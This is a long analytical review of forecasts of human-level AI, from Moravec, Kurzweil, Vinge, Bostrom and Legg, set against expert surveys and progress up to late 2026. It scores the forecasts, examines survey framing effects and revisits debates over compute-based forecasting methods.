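Legg has dealt with the same ambiguity by defining two levels of AGI. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Full AGI could achieve everything human minds can, including what only exceptional people manage, such as developing a new theory in physics. He still gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, and expected full AGI some years later.

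The lower standard fits his 2009 forecast better, since "roughly human-level" suggests a typical person more than Einstein. He proposed a two-stage test for it. The system would first have to match typical people on a large set of tasks. A team would then spend a few months looking for any ordinary cognitive task on which it still failed, and the system would count as minimal AGI only if they found none.

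One ordinary failure is enough to fail this test, so famous results don't show that a system would pass it. Legg thought the systems of late 2025 would still fail because they were weak at learning continually, as a new employee does over months in a job, and at some kinds of visual reasoning. So by his account, AI had not reached even the lower level in 2025, the year he had considered most likely.

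Progress since then has been fast, at least on work that researchers can measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025 this was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks. It also reported that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

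Most of these tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure is for tasks with answers that can be checked. Few employers would keep a person who failed half of their three-day assignments. But a typical person could not do most of METR's tasks. The models are far above Legg's minimal standard in some kinds of work but may still fall below it in others.

In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Google DeepMind considers AGI close. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expects it within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). That means 2028 or 2029, close to Legg's date, but Hassabis seems to have something nearer to full AGI in mind. His standard is human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether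 an AI that knew only the physics of the early twentieth century could come up with general relativity.

### Moravec's robots

Moravec's forecast is the furthest from coming true, because it requires a capable body as well as a mind. He pictured advancing computers as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with theorem proving and chess in the foothills and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction among the peaks.

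He got part of the order right. AI systems now prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, while robots still struggle with housework. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household robot NEO in October 2025, it planned for human operators to guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. In his 2024 interview, Kurzweil cited a robot whose fingers could open a bottle as a sign of progress, but said that machines could not yet move just like a person. Robots have improved since, but no company sells one that can walk into an unfamiliar house or workshop and do any manual work a person could.

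Social interaction is the exception to Moravec's order, because language models can already pass for people in conversation, at least in short text exchanges. Moravec had assumed that conversation depended on the same deep, unconscious abilities as seeing and moving. Developers found instead that a model could learn much of it from written language, which is far more plentiful than recordings of what hands feel and do.

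Moravec's predicted dates for this machine range from 2028 to 2050, so none has passed yet. The 2028 date now looks doubtful if "human equivalence" includes physical abilities, but quite possible if it doesn't.

### Superintelligence and the proofs of 2026

Bostrom's definition requires AI to outperform the best people, and AI has begun to do so in mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. It also reports that other systems proved that major classes of algebraic problems differ in difficulty, and that a 16-year-old student solved combinatorial problems with AI software she ran from her laptop.

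These results would have astonished most mathematicians in 1998, and they meet Bostrom's standard for at least part of one field, though not yet for "practically every field". Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof line by line, so a system can try a huge number of ideas and keep the ones that work. The same ten days also brought a proposed framework for a quantum theory of gravity, but no program can verify it, so physicists will need experiments. VentureBeat also notes that people still set the research agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. A superintelligence as Bostrom defines it would do those things better than people as well.

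Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in December 2026 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He spoke of models becoming much smarter than people as still to come, and wanted governments to limit how far and how fast this goes. The singularity has no agreed threshold, as Sanders points out, so Altman's remark can't confirm Kurzweil's date of 2045 or Vinge's of 2030. Kurzweil did set a threshold for 2045, but it is an amount of computing power, and most of what people mean by a singularity could happen long before the world reaches it.

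### Already here, or twenty years away

Some researchers think human-level AI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, argued this in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). Their criterion was generality. Earlier programs did one task each, while a language model can attempt almost any task described to it, including ones its developers never planned for. They compared these models with ENIAC, a 1940s computer that was already general-purpose even though later machines outperformed it.

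All four forecasters described a machine that does the work as well as people do. The models of 2023 could attempt almost anything but did much of it badly, so generality is a poor measure of whether the forecasts came true. By that measure, Legg's forecast came true at least two years before his most likely date.

The economist John Quiggin thinks superhuman AI is still twenty years away, "like fusion power". In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book because he found that it already answered most of the current claims. The fusion comparison implies that the date keeps receding, which fits Moravec's forecasts up to the 1990s but not the record since then. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since 1999 and Legg to about 2028 since 2009, and both dates are now two or three years away.

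### The forecasts graded

In the table, "open" means the event has not happened and its deadline has not passed. Vinge's and Bostrom's forecasts count as open despite the mathematical proofs, because both were about intelligence in general.

| Forecast | Named event | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | machines that think as well as people, if software kept pace | about 1988 | missed |
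| Moravec, 1988 | human equivalence | 2028 | open |
| Moravec, 1988 | robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | open |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 | open |
| Moravec, 1998 and 1999 | robots that match people in perception, movement and reasoning | 2038 to 2050 | open; manual skill is furthest behind |
| Bostrom, 1998 | superintelligence in practically every field | 2033 | open |
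| Kurzweil, 1999 | a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | partly met, in short tests |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | a computer passes under the rules of the bet | end of 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | the singularity | 2045 | open |
| Legg, 2009 | roughly human-level general AI | most likely 2025; 90% range ends in 2036 | most likely year missed; range open |

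## Comparison with forecasts based on expert judgment

As of late 2026, Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI and Legg's of about 2028 look plausible. This supports hardware extrapolation only if informed people who relied on their overall impression did worse. A fair test would compare forecasts of similar events, made at about the same time and with stated probabilities.

Most of the compute-centric forecasts cannot be compared with an expert survey from the same time. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, knew of no survey about human-level AI in the three decades after a 1972 poll. Nobody can therefore say what a typical AI researcher expected when Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988 or Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. Only Legg's 2009 forecast both gave probabilities and came in the same year as a survey of AI researchers.

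### Two early polls

The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the 1972 poll, though it is unclear whether he ran it (AI Impacts, *Michie Survey*). Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the answers as percentages: 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people, in which case the median answer was fifty years, or 2022.

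Moravec made his first dated forecast six years after this poll of 62 computer scientists. He expected machines that think as well as people in about 1988, if software kept pace. The poll's median forecast was also too early, but by far less, and 25 respondents gave more than fifty years, which may still turn out to be right. In the only comparison available from the 1970s, the experts' judgment was clearly more accurate than the calculation. Grace used the poll to question whether early AI researchers were absurdly optimistic, a reputation based on a few published predictions.

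The next poll was held in 2006 at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where the field of AI began. The participants included many prominent AI researchers, some graduate students and a few theoreticians. The organisers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them. The organisers asked when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 9 chose a date within 25 years, 14 chose 26 to 50 years, 50 chose more than 50 years and 50 chose "never".

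The year before, Kurzweil had repeated in a book his 2029 date for a machine passing a Turing test. Only 7% of the voters thought machines could match people in everything by about then. Passing a Turing test requires less than that, so the disagreement was smaller than it looks, but still large.

Another question bears on Kurzweil's argument about software, which was that human-level AI would follow once people understood how the brain works. Of 89 voters, 25 (28%) thought that within 25 years people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. That is four times the share who expected machines to match people by then. Many voters apparently expected a long delay between understanding the brain and building the machine.

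### Surveys that asked for probabilities

In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers who wanted to build general AI. The median participant gave a 10% chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. When participants asked which Turing test to consider, the survey team suggested an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test through tricks. AI Impacts thought people at such a conference were probably much more optimistic than other AI researchers.

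The survey also asked these experts how their forecasts would change if the field received $100 billion (a typing error made it $1 billion for some of them), and their dates moved by only a few years. They now seem to have seriously underestimated the effect of money. With a fixed budget, developers would have reached a training run of 10^26 operations nine or ten years later than they did.

Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 responses. To avoid arguments about what intelligence is, they asked when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, almost the same as in the 2009 survey. The mean date for 50% was later, at 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very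 late answers raised the average.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while 40% chose artificial neural networks and 37% chose faster hardware. They found no relevant correlation between these choices and the dates respondents predicted. So the experts who thought hardware was important either did not base their forecasts on it the way Moravec and Kurzweil had, or did so without reaching noticeably different dates.

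Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. As of October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as "coming soon". The respondents had all published at leading AI conferences. They were asked when machines, without help, would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a harder standard than Müller and Bostrom's. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, and the other half gave the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves into one forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment, so the published date depends partly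 on the analysts.

The most recent survey is from April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065.

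These dates make the forecast look earlier than it is, because they leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The median year is then in the late 2050s.

### How the dates moved

| Survey | Answers | Event | Median or 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | about 62 | intelligence at adult human level | 2022 | 50 |
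| Dartmouth anniversary, 2006 | 123 | simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | after 2056 | more than 50 |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 | Turing test | 2040 | 31 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | human-level machine intelligence | 2050 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 to 2013 | 170 | most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | about 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2058 | 42 |
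| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | the same | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,714 | the same | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | expert panel | nearly all non-physical work, at a high professional level | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

Kurzweil kept to 2029 from 2006 to 2026, and Legg kept to about 2028 from 2009. The survey dates moved from 2040 to 2060 and then part of the way back, but much of this movement comes from asking different people about different events. The AI Impacts surveys are easier to compare. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the 2022 survey repeated the wording of the 2016 one, and the response rates were similar (17% and 21%). The date hardly changed between those two surveys, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

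Only 45 people answered both the 2016 and the 2022 survey, so most of the evidence is about groups rather than individuals changing their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* is an exception, because it recontacted some of the 2016 respondents in 2019. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076, which made the expected wait eleven years longer than it had been in 2016. Google researchers introduced the Transformer during those three years and GPT-3 followed in 2020, so these experts had become more pessimistic just before progress sped up.

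Forecasts based on computing power don't always give earlier dates than expert surveys do. Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median of 2053, close to the survey results of the time.

Kurzweil and Legg do not deserve credit for consistency alone, because a forecaster who ignores all new evidence will also be consistent. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes a passage in which Kurzweil claims this credit, calling 2029 one of his "key (and consistent) predictions". He kept that date even though the $1,000 computer he had expected by about 2020 did not arrive. Legg's consistency is somewhat more impressive, because he reviewed his forecast every year and recalculated it in 2009, but his new mean was only three years later than his old date.

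### The people and the question

The choice of respondents can change the median forecast by up to ten years. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people who had attended conferences on general AI gave a median of 2040. The medians were between 2048 and 2050 for the other three groups: participants at a conference on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI authors. The overall median was 2040 partly because the general AI group had the highest response rate, at 65%, compared with 29% for the most cited authors and 10% for the Greek association.

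AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a more extreme example, a survey of 421 people conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. AI Impacts had used the same definition in 2023 and got 2047. Most of the AI Digest respondents who had worked in AI had done so for five years or less, and Epoch AI considered the respondents' views fairly common among people concerned with AI safety. The survey's results support the claim that expert judgment agreed with Kurzweil, but those of almost every other survey contradict it.

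The wording of the question matters even more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans was 2047, but the 50% date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later. Full automation also depends on people training or building a machine for each job, but such a long delay is hard to believe when machines can already do every task, including building other machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that optimists are more likely to work in the field.

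This inconsistency makes it hard to treat any date from a survey as the experts' considered opinion. The inputs to a compute-centric forecast are visible, so a critic can replace one and recalculate, but the forecaster may have chosen the wrong inputs altogether.

### Forecasts that have already come due

Most of these dates are still in the future, but forecasters have also predicted progress over one or two years, which is easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd says he also underestimated progress in his March 2025 forecasts,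 although people had accused him of believing company hype.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted in April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The best result when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the median expert had expected over about eight months was therefore reported in less than three weeks.

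In 2025, the institute's experts also disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them gave a chance of 81% and another quarter gave 30%. VentureBeat reported that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems.

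Experts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve in recent years, so their later dates for human-level AI may also be too late. But AI has improved fastest at work whose answers a computer can check, such as software tasks and mathematical proofs. A forecaster could badly underestimate progress on this kind of work and still be right that the last few human skills will take decades.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

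Armstrong and Sotala studied published forecasts, whereas surveys collect answers from people who might never have published one. They used a database of 257 statements about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

Armstrong and Sotala first gave reasons to expect experts to predict human-level AI poorly. Experts develop good judgment when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, as chess players do. People predicting human-level AI get no such feedback, because the event happens once and may be decades away. Armstrong and Sotala were also sceptical of forecasts they summarised as "Moore's law hence AI". People who make these forecasts treat AI as the result of a known amount of steady work,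 which is fairly predictable, but usually don't argue that no new insight is needed.

They then tested two popular explanations for bad predictions:

- **People predict AI just before their own deaths.** For 55 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the dates fell within five years of it, so they rejected this explanation.
- **AI is always 15 to 25 years away.** Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 of the 33 others (39%). They called this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

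They concluded from the second result that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts. They also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread, and suggested that newer predictions might share the same biases. The comparison with failed predictions is weak because only short-range forecasts could have failed by 2012, which excludes, for example, a 75-year forecast made in 1960.

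Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) conclusion about experts was wrong, or at least their data did not support it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. They had used a column for whether the prediction rested on "expert authority", which apparently meant an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. An expert who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

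Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's field:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although the data are sparse. Researchers working on general AI resemble futurists more than they resemble other AI researchers, which fits the difference between groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, so this tendency remained after the correction, though it was weaker.

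Legg's 2009 forecast falls within this favourite range, since its most likely year (2025) was 16 years ahead and its mean (2028) was 19. Kurzweil's 1999 forecast, at 30 years ahead, falls outside it. The habit of predicting AI about 20 years ahead could explain why Legg's date seemed reasonable to him, but it can't explain why he kept that date, since a forecaster following the habit would now predict 2046.

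*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a 2014 paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, lists "the superiority of models over expert judgement" among its lessons. In other fields, simple formulas do often beat experts at tasks where researchers can check many predictions. But human-level AI has only one arrival date to check predictions against, and Moravec's 1978 calculation did worse than the 1972 poll.

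### Scoring Legg against the surveys

Legg's 2009 forecast can compete with the AGI-09 survey under a rule that takes account of probabilities. The one used here is the quantile score, which penalises each stated date by how far it is from the actual arrival:

- for the 50% date, half a point for each year of error in either direction;
- for the 10% date, 0.1 points for each year that AI arrives later, but 0.9 for each year that it arrives earlier;
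- for the 90% date, 0.9 points for each year that AI arrives later, but 0.1 for each year that it arrives earlier.

The forecast with the lowest total penalty scores best. A forecaster who gives only a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2020 expects it to arrive after 2020, so the penalty is larger if it comes sooner. On average, forecasters score best by giving the dates they believe. A very wide range is more likely to include the actual date, but it is penalized because its outer dates are far from that date.

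Legg did not state all three dates in 2009, but the log-normal curve that matches his mode of 2025 and mean of 2028 puts them at 2021, 2027 and 2036. If AI arrives in 2030, he loses 0.9 points for the first date (nine years at 0.1), 1.5 for the second (three years at 0.5) and 0.6 for the third (six years at 0.1), for a total of 3.0. The table also includes scores for Müller and Bostrom's survey and for the wider forecast from Legg's 2011 interview.

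| Forecast | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | AI arrives in 2026 | In 2030 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | 2021, 2027, 2036 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Legg, 2011 | 2018, 2028, 2050 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 9.2 |
| AGI-09 survey, 2009 | 2020, 2040, 2075 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 to 2013 | 2022, 2040, 2075 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 5.3 |

Legg's forecasts are much more accurate than the surveys if human-level AI arrives in 2026 or 2030, but less accurate if it arrives in 2040. The crossover falls between 2036 and 2037, whichever of his forecasts and whichever survey are compared.

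Legg's narrow range, which Carl Shulman had criticised in 2009, scores 2.2 points better than the 2011 version if AI arrives in 2026 and 2.8 points worse if it arrives in 2040. The risk in using the narrow range was therefore not very large over these dates, but its disadvantage becomes much greater if AI arrives after 2050.

The AGI-09 dates are for passing a Turing test, while Legg predicted roughly human-level AI. The AGI-09 respondents also gave 50% dates of 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize, so their date for Legg's event might have been a few years before or after 2040. Müller and Bostrom's definition is closer to Legg's, and the scores are almost identical.

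The 2026 expert panel's answers suggest that Legg's prediction will probably be wrong. They imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though the panel's definition is stricter than "roughly human-level" and its short-range forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's chief executive expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, which would make Legg's prediction clearly correct.

### Kurzweil's other predictions

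Legg's forecast differs from a survey in who made it as well as in method. Kurzweil's forecasts allow a comparison of methods within one person's work, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains both extrapolations of computing trends and many predictions about how people would use the technology.

In a project that Armstrong organised, 34 volunteers assessed 105 of the book's statements about 2019. They rated about half false and only about an eighth true, with the rest in between. Volunteers rated Kurzweil's statements about 2009 more favourably. Kurzweil's own assessment was much more generous, claiming that 86% of his predictions for 2009 were correct.

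Some of this gap comes from vague wording, which gives a grader room to decide what counts. If Kurzweil writes that a device is common, he can point to a product on sale, while a volunteer may ask how many people own one. Kurzweil has a stake in how his predictions are graded, so the volunteers' ratings are better evidence. It is also harder to predict twenty years ahead than ten.

Kurzweil's forecast of the computing power that $4,000 would buy in 2019 was also wrong, but its error can be measured because the forecast was numerical. At 16-bit precision, $4,000 bought one thirty-seventh of the computing power he predicted, a shortfall of about five doublings. That is a delay of roughly five years if price-performance doubles every year, as he assumed, or 13 years if it doubles every two and a half years, as Epoch AI measured for graphics cards.

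Many of his other predictions can't be late in this sense. He expected keyboards to be rare by 2019, for example, but trends in computing power don't show when people will stop wanting to type. Faster computers made speech recognition good enough for many uses, but people in offices kept their keyboards.

Kurzweil's extrapolations were somewhat more accurate than his judgments about daily life, but they were also much too optimistic. His best forecast, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, is hard to assign to either kind because he calculated when the hardware would be ready but not how much later the software would follow.

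## Sound reasoning or luck

Some writers now credit the early forecasters, especially Moravec, with having understood AI better than the researchers who ignored them. Some of their dates look good, but that isn't enough to show this, because a forecaster can pick a good year for bad reasons, and if enough people pick years, one of them will be close by chance.

### The case for vindication

Gwern wrote *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* for a journalist who, in April 2026, arranged Moravec's first interview in many years. Gwern treats Moravec's "vindication" as settled and asks why hardly anyone believed that computing power would turn into intelligence. Gwern also calls Moravec's 1988 prediction that about $1,000 would buy 10^13 operations per second by the 2030s "remarkably accurate".

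That is generous, because although the hardware did arrive before the deadline, Moravec's trend implied that a $1,000 computer in 2017 would be about 400 times slower than it was. Gwern generated the questions quickly with an AI prompt, so their wording may not reflect a considered verdict. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro objected to the list and suggested another, with a question for Moravec about which part of his forecast was "genuinely right" and which was "accidentally right".

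Samuel Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* argues the case at more length and calls it the "Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie, who now evaluates AI models, used to design computer vision systems at Oxford. He had spent months building specialised knowledge into his networks when, in early 2021, a simple system trained with far more computation beat them. He later found that Moravec had made the general argument in 1976.

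Moravec argued partly from biology. Intelligence evolved more or less separately in octopuses and their relatives, in birds, in whales and dolphins, and in primates, so it probably doesn't depend on a lucky accident in one kind of brain. He thought the common ingredient was processing power. He compared AI research with early aviation, where inventors built elegant machines with flapping wings but lacked a strong enough engine: "With enough power, anything will fly." Albanie connects this with *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that general methods that can use more computation, such as search and learning, have repeatedly beaten programs with human knowledge built in.

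Albanie's experience in computer vision is good evidence that scale can outperform expertise, but weaker evidence that it always will. Researchers adopt this view when scale succeeds in their own field, so there are no similar accounts from fields where it hasn't yet succeeded.

Moravec himself attributed his foresight partly to luck in the interview retold in Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. Moravec, who was 77 and retired, said that AI was broadly on track and would not take much longer. He also admitted that he had made a large mistake in expecting engineers to write the software for advanced AI as separate modules, each programmed for a particular ability. Neural networks develop their abilities from data instead, and he was astonished that they could pass a Turing test so soon.

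Moravec had plenty of opportunity to take neural networks seriously, because Geoffrey Hinton was developing modern ones on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. But Moravec thought Hinton was imitating a structure that nobody understood, like islanders who build a bamboo control tower and expect aeroplanes to land. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) notes that *Mind Children* hardly mentions neural networks as a route to AI, although they were fashionable at the time and Moravec took his estimate of the necessary computing power from the brain.

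### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

The main complaint about Moravec's own forecasts resembles his complaint about Hinton. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that nobody can ever predict when AI will arrive from how much computation the brain does, because a machine will use computation differently. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. An AI program might need a million times as much computation as a brain or a thousandth as much, depending on methods nobody has invented yet, and the requirement falls as researchers find better methods.

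Yudkowsky, Moravec's best-known critic, also expected new methods to make calculations based on computing power irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains this argument with the example of aeroplanes, which people could not build in 1900 but could in 1920. Moravec's supporters appeal to the history of flight too. Moravec thought it showed that engineers needed more power, while Yudkowsky thought it showed that they needed to learn how to build an aeroplane.

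In the comments under the dialogue, Gwern read Moravec as predicting only when hardware would become cheap enough for serious research, and added that deep learning also took off only some time after chips became cheap enough. Much of Yudkowsky's point stands even on this reading, because if the time between hardware and AI is unknown, the hardware date is only the earliest date at which AI becomes likely.

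Carl Shulman defended a stronger view, that forecasters should focus mostly on hardware. He conceded to Vanessa Kosoy that two quantities which rise together can't be separated by looking at the trend alone, but he pointed to events that changed one without the other:

- researchers have run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones;
- chips stopped getting faster in the old way when engineers could no longer lower their voltage;
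- graphics cards suddenly gave AI researchers much more computing power.

He thought that such evidence usually gave hardware the larger share of progress, measured in doublings. Paul Christiano's chess comparison was one example.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, doubted that chess could settle the matter. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computation for linear gains in rating. If ordinary intellectual work behaves the same way, a huge increase in computing power might bring only modest improvement, and the right algorithm could be worth more than twenty orders of magnitude of hardware. Shulman replied that new algorithms often don't work well on old machines, which suggests that people develop much of their software to exploit new hardware. Steiner pointed out that modern chess programs do beat old ones on old machines, unless the machines have too little memory to load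 them.

Kosoy looked for a version of Moravec's idea that would still hold despite Yudkowsky's criticism. If researchers always find the best algorithm soon after the hardware for it appears, machines should match the brain by the time they have as much computing power, or earlier if evolution's algorithm was not the best. The brain's computing power would then be an upper limit on what machines need, even though they use computation differently. But she noted that computers had already passed Moravec's figure in 2021 without any human-level AI. Either his figure was too low, or researchers don't find the algorithms that quickly, or the comparison has to include training.

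So far Yudkowsky seems right about Cotra's forecasting method, but wrong to expect a breakthrough that would replace existing AI methods. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no such breakthrough and only two changes in the trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, and around 2024 the length of tasks that models could complete started rising faster, after developers let them do more computation before answering. Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra's model predicted because he thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would find a better one first. His early date now looks good because existing methods improved faster than Cotra had assumed, so his success was also partly luck.

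### Predictions for the years in between

A forecaster who understands how a technology develops should also get the intermediate steps roughly right. Moravec predicted four generations of robots. The first, around 2010, would have the mind of a lizard and follow their programs. Robots like mice would learn from experience by about 2020, robots like monkeys would rehearse tasks in a mental model of the world by about 2030, and robots like people would add reasoning by about 2040. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), an interview with Moravec for *Wired*, has an early version of this schedule, with universal robots capable of complex operations by 2010. A collection of old predictions at Elon University quotes Moravec as saying in the same interview that by 2040 "there will be no job people can do better than robots".

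| Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: factory vehicles that find their own way through unmapped areas | about 2000 | late; his own company was still developing one in 2004 |
| Moravec: small robot vacuum cleaners for the home | 2005 | on sale from 2002, though they could not map a room |
| Moravec: multipurpose robots with the mind of a lizard | 2010 | missed |
| Moravec: robots that learn as a mouse does | 2020 | in laboratories, but not as a general-purpose product |
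| Moravec: robots with the mind of a monkey | 2030 | open |
| Legg: a learned "proto-AGI" | end of 2019 | nearest match in 2022 |

The vacuum cleaner is the clearest success, but Moravec holds it to a stricter standard than the one used in the table. He told his interviewer that the robot vacuum he owns now is the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s. The computing power of early mobile robots wasn't much ahead of his schedule either. In 2004 Moravec wrote that his company's vehicles used about a billion operations per second, which he reckoned made them about as clever as a guppy.

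The multipurpose robot is at least sixteen years late. The Chinese start-up Spirit AI says its robots succeed at simple tasks in structured living rooms 90% of the time, according to International Business Times' *Humanoid Robots Are Closing In on Their 'ChatGPT Moment,' Chinese Startup Says* (2026). If each task succeeds or fails independently, such a robot would complete ten in a row only about 35% of the time. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* lists untangling cables and chopping vegetables among the tasks that are still hard for robots.

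A shortage of computing power does not explain these failures, because chips fast enough for Moravec's lizard-level and mouse-level robots have been cheap for years. Moravec also got the order wrong. He expected reasoning to come last, built on animal skills, but language models can reason without ever having had a body. Gwern asks where GPT-3 would fit among the four generations, and there is no good answer. Anyone who had used Moravec's robots to track progress would have concluded in 2020, just before language models took off, that AI was far behind schedule.

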